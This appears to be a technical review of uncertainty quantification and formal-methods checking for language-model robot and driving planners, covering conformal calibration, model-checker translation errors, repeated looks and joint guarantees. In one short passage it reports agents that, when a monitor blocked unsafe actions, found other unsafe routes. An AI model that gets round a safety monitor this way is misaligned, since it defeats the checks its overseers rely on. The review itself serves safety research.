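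The guarantee is about plans that satisfy all the rules, but the published formula for the calibration scores includes any plan that satisfies at least one. Almost every plan does, since one of the ten rules requires only that the car eventually do something other than wait. The formula may be a misprint, because the procedure for selecting fine-tuning data requires plans to satisfy all the rules.

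Despite these problems, the average decision scores in the paper are close to the measured compliance rates. For the three versions of the planner with both figures, the average scores were 0.306, 0.931 and 0.955, and the compliance rates were 0.316, 0.933 and 0.959. Omitting failing plans should matter little for the two fine-tuned versions, because few of their plans fail. If 96% of the calibration plans comply, the repair can change a score by at most four percentage points. The agreement for the untuned model is harder to explain, because the published formula doesn't depend on how many plans fail. The program may differ from the printed formula, or the agreement may be a coincidence. An average also can't show whether the score separates good plans from bad ones.

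### Errors in translating the plan

The decision score depends on the checker's verdicts, which can be wrong if the chain of states misrepresents the plan. A sample plan from Bhatt and colleagues includes the step "Turn right if there are no pedestrians." The procedure as printed labels a state with every proposition its phrase mentions, so this state would be labeled "turn right" and "pedestrian". The checker would then find that the plan breaks the rule that the car must wait when a pedestrian is present, even though the instruction is safe. To reduce such errors, the prompt includes example plans that encourage the model to use a fixed vocabulary and sentence structure.

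Every plan breaks two of the rules in its final state because that state is unlabelled. One rule requires the car to wait, move forward or turn in every state, and the other requires it to move forward wherever there is neither a stop sign nor a traffic light. Most of the fine-tuned models' plans still passed, so the program used in the tests presumably treats the final state differently. A sample NuSMV file in the paper's appendix gives the car an action in every state, starting with "wait".

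Even with that change, an observed pedestrian appears only in the first state unless the plan mentions them. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the plan is "move forward", the car waits in the first state and moves in the next. The pedestrian is no longer among the labels in that second state, so the dangerous plan passes the pedestrian rule.

Engineers can avoid this by modelling the street as well as the plan. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), earlier work by the same group, builds a model of each driving scenario and checks the plan inside it, so the check can cover different ways the scene might develop. A pedestrian might step out while the car is moving, and the pedestrian rule in RepV allows for this by giving the car until the next state to stop.

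Language models can do the translation instead of a fixed procedure, but they make errors. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn written plans and their goals into Kripke structures and temporal-logic formulas, which were then run through the model checker NuSMV. About 7% of the outputs were unusable, and the verdicts on the rest were right 95.9% of the time. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it judged the plans directly. Some translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The plans came from a simplified benchmark that was easy for GPT-5, so the comparison may not hold for harder plans. But it shows that translation can introduce more errors than the checker removes.

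### Missing and conflicting rules

A model checker tests a plan only against the rules someone has written. None of the ten driving rules requires the car to stop at a stop sign. The only one about what to do at a stop sign forbids the car to keep waiting when there are no cars or pedestrians. Yang and colleagues include a rule about stopping in their later list. The calibration tasks also include U-turns, which aren't among the actions the rules permit. Unless the program counts a U-turn as a left turn, every plan that contains one will fail.

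Rules can also conflict. On a street with a pedestrian but no stop sign or traffic light, one rule requires the car to wait and another requires it to move forward. No action satisfies both, so every plan fails, including a plan to wait for the pedestrian. If such scenes are common, the compliance rate will understate how well the planner behaves.

Another conflict arises when the passenger wants to turn left at a green light and another car is approaching. The rules forbid turning left in front of that car, and if there is no pedestrian, the green-light rule forbids the passenger's car to keep waiting. The passenger's car can obey both rules only by driving straight on or turning right.

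Neither action would take the passenger where they wanted to go, but the checker would find no violation, because none of the ten rules mentions the task. One example plan in the prompt has this fault. The instruction is to turn left at the traffic light, but the plan is to wait for the green light, wait for a car and then move forward. A plan can therefore get a high decision score and still go the wrong way.

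Temporal logic can also describe the task. In HERACLEs, the planner that links sub-tasks with logical formulas, Wang and colleagues write the whole mission as a formula that the robot must satisfy in a finite number of steps, but they exclude the "always" operator, which nearly all the driving rules use. A robot would need both kinds of formula to reach its destination while obeying the rules.

### Who writes the rules?

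Writing rules in temporal logic takes expertise, so several recent systems have a language model do it. *VeriPlan* (2025) translates a user's plain-language rules into logic, then presents them in plain language for the user to confirm. In *As You Wish* (2026), a system for farm robots, language models write both the mission plan and the rules for verifying it. If the models misinterpret the farmer's instructions in the same way, a wrong plan can pass verification.

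Such misunderstandings may be common. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain because each claim rests on one or two studies.

Conformal methods can help a system decide when to reject a translation. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates an instruction several times and checks how often the results agree. It also translates the formula back into plain language and compares it with the original. The system accepts a formula only if the combined score reaches a calibrated threshold, which limits how often a formula is both accepted and wrong. The calibration counts the wrong translations that a threshold would accept, which the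 published decision score omits. In the example of 100 equally confident plans, this method would reject every plan under a 10% limit, because accepting them would let through 70 errors.

How selective the method can be depends on how well its score separates right translations from wrong ones. For one type of temporal logic, with GPT-5.2 as the translator, a wrong translation produced less agreement than a right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For another type, with a fine-tuned LLaMA model, the figure was 87%.

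### When a plan fails the check

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that a task gets done. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents that handle customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

A checked plan can help an agent recover from a blocked action. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also deals with software agents, for tasks such as cancelling an airline reservation. The plans can branch, so a verifier checks that every possible path obeys the rules and that the agent can't get stuck partway. If a plan fails this check, the agent receives the reason and tries to repair the plan. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any action that would break a rule, and the agent can see from the plan which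 steps remain.

On 207 tasks with four models, no agent using Soteria broke a written rule, while the best alternative complied at most 93% of the time. Soteria also completed more tasks than the best alternative for every model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Perfect compliance is expected, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define compliance. Compliance would still be perfect if a rule were missing or mistranslated, so He and colleagues went through the policies clause by clause to check that each enforceable rule about changing data had a specification.

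## What should the robot do when one of the two uncertainties is high?

A robot can look again when it may have misread the scene, or refuse to carry out a plan that probably breaks a rule. When an instruction is unclear, it can ask a person, as KnowNo's robots do. If errors persist, its developers can retrain it.

### The run-time procedure

Bhatt and colleagues use two thresholds, $t_p$ for the perception score and $t_d$ for the decision score:

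1. Take an image and compute its perception score $u_p$.
2. If $u_p < t_p$, turn the camera, switch to another camera or wait a moment, then return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, give the image and the instruction to the planner, which writes a plan and gives its confidence $c$ that the plan obeys the rules.
4. Discard the plan if $c$ is below 0.5. Otherwise compute the decision score $u_d$.
5. Carry out the plan if $u_d \geq t_d$, and discard it if not.

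The procedure ends when the robot discards a plan, with no step for asking a person and no fallback action. It is usually safe for a robot arm to do nothing, but a car in the middle of a junction needs a safe default, such as pulling over. Step 2 also doesn't limit how many times the robot can look.

### The cost of looking again

Step 2 is called active sensing. Bhatt and colleagues measured its overhead with their fine-tuned planner at five thresholds, setting $t_p$ and $t_d$ to the same value each time.

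| Threshold | Average number of extra looks | Probability that a plan obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.857 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.904 |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.959 |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 3.65 | 0.981 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.88 looks per scene and improves compliance by 10.2 percentage points. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another 2.47 looks but improves compliance by only 2.2 points, about a thirteenth as much per extra look.

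It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from looking again, because the decision threshold also rises, which makes the robot reject more plans. If Bhatt and colleagues counted only the plans that passed, compliance could rise without any new images. They don't report how many plans the robot rejected.

The averages again suggest a small test, since all five match a whole number of looks divided by 17 scenes. At the highest threshold, the total would be 62 extra looks, and a few difficult scenes could account for most of them.

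Bhatt and colleagues say these results come from the Carla simulator, but the compliance figure of 0.959 at 0.7 also appears in their real-world results for the same fine-tuned planner. This could be a coincidence, or one of the results may be mislabelled.

In 50 real driving scenes, active sensing raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936. Some increase was inevitable, because the robot kept only images that scored at least 0.7. The untuned planner's average decision score rose only from 0.279 to 0.306, so better images did little to improve its plans, which were mostly bad.

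### Why repeated looks weaken the guarantee

With one look and a threshold of $t$, the probability that the robot accepts a wrong reading is at most $1-t$. If the robot can look up to $K$ times, it accepts a wrong reading only if at least one look gives a reading that is wrong and still passes. Adding up the $K$ chances gives

$$P(\text{accepts a wrong reading}) \leq K(1-t).$$

At the threshold of 0.7 that Bhatt and colleagues used, this bound is 30% for one look, 60% for two and 90% for three. With four looks it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. Their procedure doesn't limit the number of looks, so the bound provides no guarantee at any threshold below 1.

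Statisticians call this multiple testing. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in software that may check hundreds of times per run whether its solution is good enough. Each check is another chance to stop too early.

The actual error rate depends on how often right and wrong readings pass the threshold. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a similar situation, in which a language model keeps generating answers until an imperfect checker accepts one. To apply that model to a robot, suppose, using invented figures, that only 10% of readings on a dark street are right, and that the threshold passes 90% of right readings and 10% of wrong ones. Each look then has a 9% chance of giving a right reading that passes and a 9% chance of giving a wrong one that passes.

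| Looks allowed | Chance of accepting a wrong reading, if looks are independent | Bound from adding up the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 31% | 45% |
| No limit | 50% | None |

The threshold rejects nine in ten wrong readings, but in a difficult scene, a robot that keeps looking until a reading passes will still accept a wrong one half the time. On a bright street where 90% of readings are right, the same procedure would accept a wrong one only about 1% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest in the scenes that trigger extra looks.

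In practice, a robot's looks are not independent. Two pictures taken a moment apart from the same place are nearly identical, so the second adds little risk or information. A new angle can reveal the pedestrian, but it may also produce a kind of image that the calibration set lacks, and then even the single-look bound may fail.

The robot also doesn't use any information from the images it rejects. If three unclear images suggest a pedestrian and the robot is confident that a fourth shows an empty street, the planner receives only the fourth.

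### Keeping a guarantee over several looks

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of looks and raise the threshold. The threshold $t$ must be 0.975 to keep the chance of accepting a wrong reading below 10% with up to four looks. If the scene contains five objects and the robot scores each one separately, there are 20 chances of error and $t$ must be 0.995. Many scenes would then reach the cap, because a threshold of 0.9 already required 3.65 extra looks on average. When the robot reaches the cap, it has to stop or ask for help, because using the last image would mean acting on a reading that failed the threshold.

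Engineers can instead calibrate the whole looking procedure. The robot runs the procedure on every calibration scene, and the engineers record the right answer's nonconformity score when the robot stops looking. Each scene contributes one score, so the usual guarantee applies to the final prediction set. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026) proves this for a system that examines a 3D shape in steps and stops once it is confident. The stopping rule must not use the right answer, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) is an early example of calibrating a whole procedure. Its language model samples answers until a stopping rule is met.

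Engineers must also set the stopping threshold before they calibrate. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on defects in silicon wafers, uses preliminary thresholds to decide when to stop measuring and then calculates refined ones. If the refined thresholds also alter the stopping point, the exact guarantee no longer holds. For a car, engineers would choose the stopping threshold $t_p$ on one set of scenes and calibrate on another.

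A stronger guarantee covers all the viewpoints at once. Engineers photograph each calibration scene from every viewpoint the robot might use and record the right answer's worst nonconformity score, just as they would score a task by its least confident correct step. With the chosen probability, the prediction set then contains the right answer at every viewpoint, so the robot can stop at any of them for any reason. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) proves the equivalent result for neural networks that can answer before running all their layers, and shows that engineers can change the stopping rule later without recalibrating.

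*ENCP* (2026) tested this kind of calibration on robots that navigate by written directions. Coverage fell below the target in most settings when calibration used individual steps, but met it in all of them when calibration used only the worst score from each journey. The drawback, as with KnowNo's long tasks, is larger prediction sets.

*COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the sets smaller by sharing one error limit among the looks. Suppose there are 99 calibration scenes and the error limit is 10%. To test whether "pedestrian" belongs in the set, the method labels the new scene "pedestrian" and adds it to the others, making 100. It then removes ten scenes, for example the four with the worst scores at the first look and the six worst of the remaining 96 at the second. If the new scene is among the ten, the method removes "pedestrian" from the set. When "pedestrian" is the right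 answer, the new scene is as likely as any other to be removed, so the chance of wrongly removing "pedestrian" is 10%.

Giving the two looks separate limits of 4% and 6% is also valid, but the same bad scene can then count against both. COINS never counts a scene twice, and its sets are never larger than those from separate limits. One of its applications is diagnosing skin disease, where the first stage is a clinical examination and the second is a biopsy.

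A robot could also combine evidence from all its images. In *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025) combine the p-values from several photographs of the same plant or animal. This gives smaller prediction sets while preserving coverage within each class. A robot using this method would use all three unclear pictures of a possible pedestrian instead of discarding them.

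*Co-GLANCE* (Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a later system from Bhatt's group, improves the guarantee for a single look. It pairs a drone with a four-legged robot. When the drone's confidence in detecting a person is below a calibrated threshold, the four-legged robot takes a closer look. The threshold limits the error rate among accepted detections to 20%, with 90% probability over the draw of the calibration set. On 30 test detections, the error rate fell from 36% to 20%, but the drone left half of the cases undecided, so the 20% represents about three errors in 15 accepted detections. The system keeps looking until it has a confident detection, so the problem of repeated looks remains.

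### Retraining the planner on its own good plans

Looking again can't help a planner that doesn't know the rules. Bhatt and colleagues address this with automated refinement, which generates training data without human labels:

1. Pick a random image and a random driving task.
2. Discard the image if its perception score is below $t_p$.
3. Have the planner write a plan, and run the model checker on it.
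4. Keep the image, task and plan if the plan obeys every rule.
5. Repeat until there are enough examples, then fine-tune the planner to produce the plans that passed.

Fine-tuning used 800 images from Carla and trained only the language generator. The average perception score in the real driving scenes was 0.936 both before and after, as expected, because the vision encoder did not change. Fine-tuning reduces decision errors and greatly increased compliance with the rules, but a robot that misreads carnival costumes will still misread them.

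Selecting examples this way has side effects. If the planner never writes a compliant plan for some kind of scene, the training data will have no examples of that scene. The perception filter removes pictures such as the pedestrian in shadow, so the planner gets little practice at being cautious when a scene is unclear. Because the rules don't cover the task, plans that go the wrong way can enter the data as good examples.

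Engineers have to recalibrate the decision score after fine-tuning, because the old calibration scores come from the old planner. Suppose the old planner's confidence was always between 0.5 and 0.9, and the new one gives 0.95 to every plan, good or bad. Every old calibration score is below 0.95, even for failing plans, so every new plan would get a decision score of 1 and the threshold would reject nothing. In a new calibration set, each failing plan would have a score of 0.95, which would lower the decision score to the share of plans in the set that comply.

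Bhatt and colleagues accordingly calibrate after refinement. The perception score needs no recalibration as long as the vision encoder and projection head are unchanged.

### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

A robot may also understand a task but lack the skill to carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware policy steering, a system for robot arms that distinguishes this problem from an unclear instruction.

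The arm's control program first proposes ten possible movements. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would record, simulates the outcome of each. A multimodal model describes the outcomes in words, and another chooses among the descriptions and an extra option, "none of the above". Conformal prediction then determines which options to keep:

- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
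- If several options remain, the robot asks the person to clarify the instruction.
- If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes control and corrects the movement. A small added network then learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues changed KnowNo's calibration so that the prediction set is likely to contain every acceptable option instead of at least one. They score each step by the acceptable option with the lowest confidence. In KnowNo's example of the soda and the two drawers, the robot should then ask instead of guessing.

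They also reduce overconfidence before calibration. If the instruction is to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model lists the possible meanings $\theta$ and estimates how likely each one is. It then rates every option $y$ under each meaning and averages the results:

$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, "none of the above" still gets some weight because the user might be left-handed.

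Yuan and colleagues tested a physical robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. They calibrated on 80 scenarios with a target of 85%. On 20 ambiguous instructions, the control program alone succeeded 35% of the time. An uncalibrated model that chose among the movements raised this to 50%, calibrated questions raised it to 65%, and training on human corrections raised it to 80%. Each 15-point increase represents only three trials.

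Human help took up 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several trained controllers disagreed. The 6% counts each question as a single step, so it probably understates the interruption.

Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after training because the proposed movements change. However, the robot keeps asking questions until one option remains, and each question is another chance for that option to be wrong. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct, so the system has no response, such as looking again, when it misreads a scene.

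### Telling a bad view from a changed scene

*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on misreadings while a robot carries out a plan. Its system, VAP-TAMP, checks before each action that the conditions for it hold, and afterwards that the action worked. To check that a cup is on a table, for example, it asks a multimodal model the same yes-or-no question in five wordings. If the answers differ, or the model rates the view as inadequate, the robot moves in a direction the model suggests and tries again.

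Once the answers agree and the view is adequate, the robot compares the result with its record of the scene. If there is a mismatch, which can mean the record was wrong, someone moved the cup or the robot dropped it, the robot corrects the record and makes a new plan. Resolving doubts about the view first makes the robot less likely to replan because of one bad image.

In 100 trials of household tasks, such as cutting a lemon, VAP-TAMP succeeded 88% of the time. OK-Robot, which can respond to unexpected situations but does not seek better views, succeeded 76% of the time, and COWP succeeded 69% of the time. Most of VAP-TAMP's failures came from handling objects. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new views, because the systems differ in other ways.

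The checks are also useful when the robot cannot change its viewpoint. In simulations with this restriction, checking both before and after each action gave a success rate of 66.5%, compared with 53.0% for checking only afterwards and 41.5% for checking only beforehand.

VAP-TAMP limits the number of views, but when it reaches the limit it accepts the latest majority answer. It also has no calibration. Agreement among five wordings of a question shows only that the model is consistent, because it can misread the image the same way each time.

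### Adjusting attention and action together

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, respond to uncertainty without taking extra pictures or asking anyone. Their method works with vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into tokens that represent movements. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities $p$ with complete certainty and with a uniform guess:

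$$u = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \text{certain}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \text{uniform}).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another, so $u$ is high when the model is close to guessing. A high $u$ makes the robot more likely to try movements other than the most probable one. If the average $u$ rises above its recent level, the vision encoder also spreads its attention more evenly over the next image.

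On long simulated tasks, the OpenVLA model succeeded 52.7% of the time. Adjusting only the choice of movement raised this to 58.0%, adjusting only attention raised it to 56.0%, and adjusting both raised it to 63.3%. On a physical arm, with 24 attempts per task, the full method raised OpenVLA's success rate from 36.1% to 55.6% with familiar objects and from 22.9% to 39.6% with unfamiliar ones.

These gains come from a single uncalibrated score that mixes perceptual and decision uncertainty, so performance can improve without separating the two. But SCALE provides no error guarantee and never refuses to act. Trying a less likely movement helped one robot arm lift an object over a bowl instead of hitting it, but a car that may have missed a pedestrian should wait.

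## Can the two uncertainties be cleanly separated, and do their guarantees combine?

Bhatt and colleagues report separate perception and decision scores, but the decision score may still contain perception errors. This depends on which objects the model checker uses to test a plan.

### Which scene should the checker use?

Suppose the system misses the pedestrian in shadow and plans to drive on, and that the checker, unlike the published one, tracks pedestrians throughout the plan. If engineers give the checker the true objects, the plan fails and counts as a decision error, even though driving on was the right choice for the empty street the system perceived. If they give it only the detected objects, the plan passes. The decision score then excludes the perception error, but it is based on an empty street instead of the real one.

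Bhatt and colleagues use the "observed objects" in their procedure but do not specify whether these are the detected objects or the true ones, which the simulator could supply for the calibration images.

Even a check against detected objects would not isolate planning errors, because the language generator never receives the object names from the projection head. If the head recognises a pedestrian but the generator does not, the plan to drive on fails the check and looks like a bad decision, although the cause is the generator's misperception of the scene.

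The published results also suggest that the two uncertainties are partly mixed. Bhatt and colleagues report that looking again reduced decision uncertainty by 35% in simulation, even though it changes the images and not the planner. A score that measured only choices in correctly read scenes should hardly change. Part of the reduction could have another cause, since a new angle or a short wait can give the planner an easier situation.

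### A test that isolates the planner

Engineers can measure the planner's errors by giving it a correct description of the scene. They run the planner twice on each scene with the same image, once with the system's own list of objects and once with the true list, and check both plans against the true objects. Both runs include a written list, so a difference between them can't come from the format.

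The table gives invented results for 100 scenes.

| | Plan right with the true list | Plan wrong with the true list |
|---|---|---|
| Plan right with the system's list | 78 | 2 |
| Plan wrong with the system's list | 9 | 11 |

With its own list, the system fails in 20 scenes. Supplying the true list fixes nine of these failures, so misreading caused them. In the other 11, the planner chooses badly even with a correct description. In two more scenes, the system succeeds only because of a lucky misreading. For example, it mistakes a green light for red and so waits for a pedestrian it had missed. Counting these two with the 11, the planner's own error rate is 13%, and a clean decision score should reflect that figure instead of the overall 20%. The score should also stay the same if engineers blur the images but still supply the true list.

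The test has two weaknesses. A planner may rely on the image more than the list, in which case some misreadings remain. Planners that sample their text can also give different plans for the same input, so engineers need to run each scene several times.

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for driving software. Their system forecasts the movement of the nearest vehicle and then plans a path. They score each path against the one the system would choose if it knew how the other vehicle would actually move. The difference measures how much bad forecasts harm the plan.

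They also hold the forecast fixed and vary its uncertainty value to isolate that value's effect on the planner. As uncertainty rises, one of their planners gives the other vehicle more room, while another relies less on the forecast and prioritizes lane keeping.

Engineers still need such tests because a system can reach a correct result from an incorrect reading. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that identify concepts in an image and then apply logical rules to them. In one benchmark, the concepts are two handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. A model trained without digit labels gave the right sum 72% of the time but identified both digits correctly only 13% of the time. It had learned to misread digits in ways that often still produced the right sum.

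### Adding the two error rates

Suppose the system misreads at most 5% of scenes and the planner, given a correct reading, chooses wrongly in at most 5%. Every failure involves either a misreading or a wrong plan from a correct reading, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \leq P(\text{misread}) + P(\text{read correctly, wrong plan}) \leq 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.$$

This is called the union bound, and it holds whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. The limit falls to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75% if the planner's 5% error rate applies only to scenes that the system read correctly. If engineers measure that rate with true descriptions of all scenes, as in the test above, only the 10% limit is certain, because the correctly read scenes might be harder to plan for than the rest.

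The bound depends on several conditions:

- The perception error rate covers whole scenes, including objects that the detector missed.
- The planner acts on the same reading that the perception error rate describes.
- The engineers judge the planner's choices against the true scene.
- Both rates apply to the kind of scene in which the robot will act.

Bhatt and colleagues' system doesn't meet the same-reading condition, and they don't state a joint bound. With both thresholds at 0.7, a repaired decision score, one object and one look, each source could contribute accepted errors in up to 30% of scenes. The combined bound would therefore allow errors in up to 60% of scenes, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

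The bound gets worse with each step of a task, because every step adds two chances of error. The table assumes a 5% chance of error from each source at each step.

| Steps | Limit on task failure from the union bound | Failure rate if steps are independent and each fails 10% of the time | Error rate per source and step for a 10% limit overall | Minimum calibration examples per source and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
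| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | 1% | 99 |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 0.5% | 199 |

The union bound treats every misreading as a failure, although mistaking a truck for a car may make no difference to the plan. Deglurkar and colleagues instead estimate how often each kind of error leads to a failure. Let $z$ be the type of scene and $l$ a combination of a module's error and its reported uncertainty. Then

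$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_z \sum_l P(\text{failure} \mid l, z)\, P(l \mid z)\, P(z).$$

Here is an invented example with one type of scene and two perception systems, A and B, feeding the same planner.

| Reading | Failure rate after such a reading | Share of readings, system A | Share of readings, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, reported as certain | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Right, reported as uncertain | 2% | 10% | 10% |
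| Wrong, reported as uncertain | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Wrong, reported as certain | 60% | 4% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate | | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Both systems read 90% of scenes correctly, but only B would satisfy a 3% limit on failures, because it reports more of its mistakes as uncertain and the planner responds with caution. The formula therefore turns a limit for the whole robot into a requirement for its perception system. It doesn't provide a conformal guarantee, because the failure rates are estimated by counting cases in a dataset.

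### Planning for every label in the set

The bound does not need to include the planner's error rate if the robot passes the whole label set to a program that checks plans exactly. Suppose a robot has to heat soup and its 95% label set for the bowl is "plastic" and "metal". Microwaving the bowl is unsafe if it is metal. Pouring the soup into a ceramic mug and microwaving the mug is safe in both cases, so the robot does that. The plan can break the safety rule only if the true label is missing from the set, which happens at most 5% of the time.

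This assumes the rules are complete and the program translates the plan correctly. If a language model judged the plans instead, engineers would have to add its error rate.

The guarantee holds no matter how many plans the robot considers, because the label set describes the scene and doesn't depend on the plan. Whenever the set contains the true label, every plan that passes is safe.

Planning this way can also reduce how often the robot needs to look again. If a shape might be a post or a bin and the same plan is safe for both, the robot doesn't need another look, even when the perception score is low. If no plan is safe for every label, the failed checks show which labels cause the conflict, and the robot can look for evidence about those.

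Bortolotti and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their classifiers. Passing a whole set of concepts through correct rules gives a set of answers with at least the same coverage. Their method, COCOCO, also calibrates a separate set of answers. It then removes any answer that none of the remaining concepts can produce, and any combination of concepts that leads to none of the remaining answers. If both original sets have 90% coverage, the union bound guarantees at least 80% coverage after this filtering.

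On chest X-rays, where the answer is the number of symptoms present, filtering reduced the average number of concept combinations from 5.3 to 2.9. Their coverage fell from 91% to 83%, close to the union bound's 80%.

The guarantee weakens if the rules are incomplete. In one set of photographs, the listed attributes can't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks, so correct attributes lead to the right answer only 80% of the time. The guaranteed coverage of the answer set falls to 62% (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1), although the measured coverage was 89%. Gaps in a robot's rules would weaken its guarantee similarly.

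### Keeping probabilities over possible worlds

RoVLaP, the planner in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, also plans for several scenes at once, but it chooses them by probability. It queries GPT-4.1 about individual facts, such as whether a cabinet is open, and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". If the most likely answer is that the fact can't be determined, RoVLaP assigns it a probability of 0.5.

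RoVLaP multiplies these probabilities to score each possible world and excludes impossible combinations. It then collects the most likely worlds until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and a planning program looks for a plan that works in all of them.

In one simulated task, the robot had to take a bowl to the sink, but the bowl was inside a closed cabinet. A model that planned directly from the image tried to grasp the bowl and failed. RoVLaP opened the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

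RoVLaP succeeded in 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones. A version that committed to a single reading succeeded in 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 15, 14 and 9 trials. On medium and hard tasks, the two methods' first plans were valid equally often, so RoVLaP's advantage there came from later steps, such as updating its probabilities and replanning.

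RoVLaP's threshold is a share of the model's own probability, so a threshold of 90% doesn't mean the true world is included 90% of the time. Repeated looks can make the probabilities worse, because RoVLaP combines images as if each provided independent evidence. If a wrong fact starts at a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.8 in every image, the combined probability rises to 0.94 after two images and 0.999 after five.

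The paper proves that RoVLaP eventually finds a valid plan if the model always favors the right answer about facts it can see. But one of the paper's examples violates this assumption because the model mistakes a radio behind the gripper for a book in the robot's hand.

Engineers could give RoVLaP a coverage guarantee by calibrating its threshold. For each calibration scene, they would add up the probabilities of the possible worlds, starting with the most likely, until they reached the true one. Setting the threshold at the usual conformal quantile of these totals would give the chosen coverage, even if the model's probabilities were inaccurate.

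### One worst-case score per scenario

Engineers can also calibrate perception and decisions together. For each calibration scenario, they record the worst nonconformity score of any true label, $s_p$, and the nonconformity score of the right action when the planner has a correct description, $s_d$. They divide each by a typical size, $\sigma_p$ or $\sigma_d$, estimated from other data, and keep the larger result:

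$$R = \max\left(\frac{s_p}{\sigma_p}, \frac{s_d}{\sigma_d}\right).$$

They then compute the conformal threshold $\hat{q}$ from these scenario scores. As in sequence-level calibration, a threshold on the worst score limits every part, so with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

$$s_p \leq \hat{q}\,\sigma_p \quad \text{and} \quad s_d \leq \hat{q}\,\sigma_d.$$

This gives a single guarantee with a separate threshold for each part. The maximum can also cover every step of a task, so the error rates don't add up over the steps.

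Suppose there are nine calibration scenarios and the target is 80%. In eight of them, the largest perception score is 0.40 and the largest decision score is 0.20. The ninth is a dark street with scores of 0.90 and 0.70. If the typical sizes are also 0.40 and 0.20, the eighth smallest value of $R$ is 1, so the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.20. The robot keeps labels whose raw confidence is at least 0.60 and actions whose raw confidence is at least 0.80.

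To guarantee 80% with the union bound, the engineers would calibrate each part at 90%. With nine scenarios, each threshold would be the largest score, 0.90 for perception and 0.70 for decisions. The robot would then keep labels with a raw confidence as low as 0.10 and actions with a raw confidence as low as 0.30. Joint calibration does better here because it counts the dark street as one failed scenario, while separate calibration counts it against both error limits.

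The robot doesn't know which label is true, so it runs the planner for every label in its set and combines the actions that remain. The combined list contains the right action at least 80% of the time. The robot can look again if the label set is large, or ask a person if several actions remain for a single label. However, the guarantee limits only the total error rate, so all the failures could come from perception.

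In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) study simulated vehicles that park using overhead images. One network predicts how an internal representation of the image will change as the vehicle moves, and another converts this prediction into positions and headings. Kim and colleagues calibrate only the positions and headings. They give each of 1,000 recorded trajectories a worst-case score, which is the largest scaled error across all coordinates and time steps.

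With a 95% target, this produces a band around the predicted path that should contain the vehicle's whole true path at least 95% of the time. The band's width can vary by coordinate and time step. The system accepts a manoeuvre only if every position within the band is safe.

In 288 trials across three parking environments, the vehicles never collided, left the permitted area or jackknifed. That result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. When Kim and colleagues removed the conformal band and checked only the predicted path, violations occurred in two of the three environments. The success rate for a tractor with a trailer also fell from 82.3% to 72.9%.

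JEPA-Shield calibrates two learned stages together, but its guarantee covers only errors in predicting the vehicle's movement. Another network marks the obstacles in the image, and the safety proof assumes that the resulting obstacle map is conservative. If that network misses a parked car, which is the kind of perception error that matters most in the shadowed street, a path through the car can pass the check.

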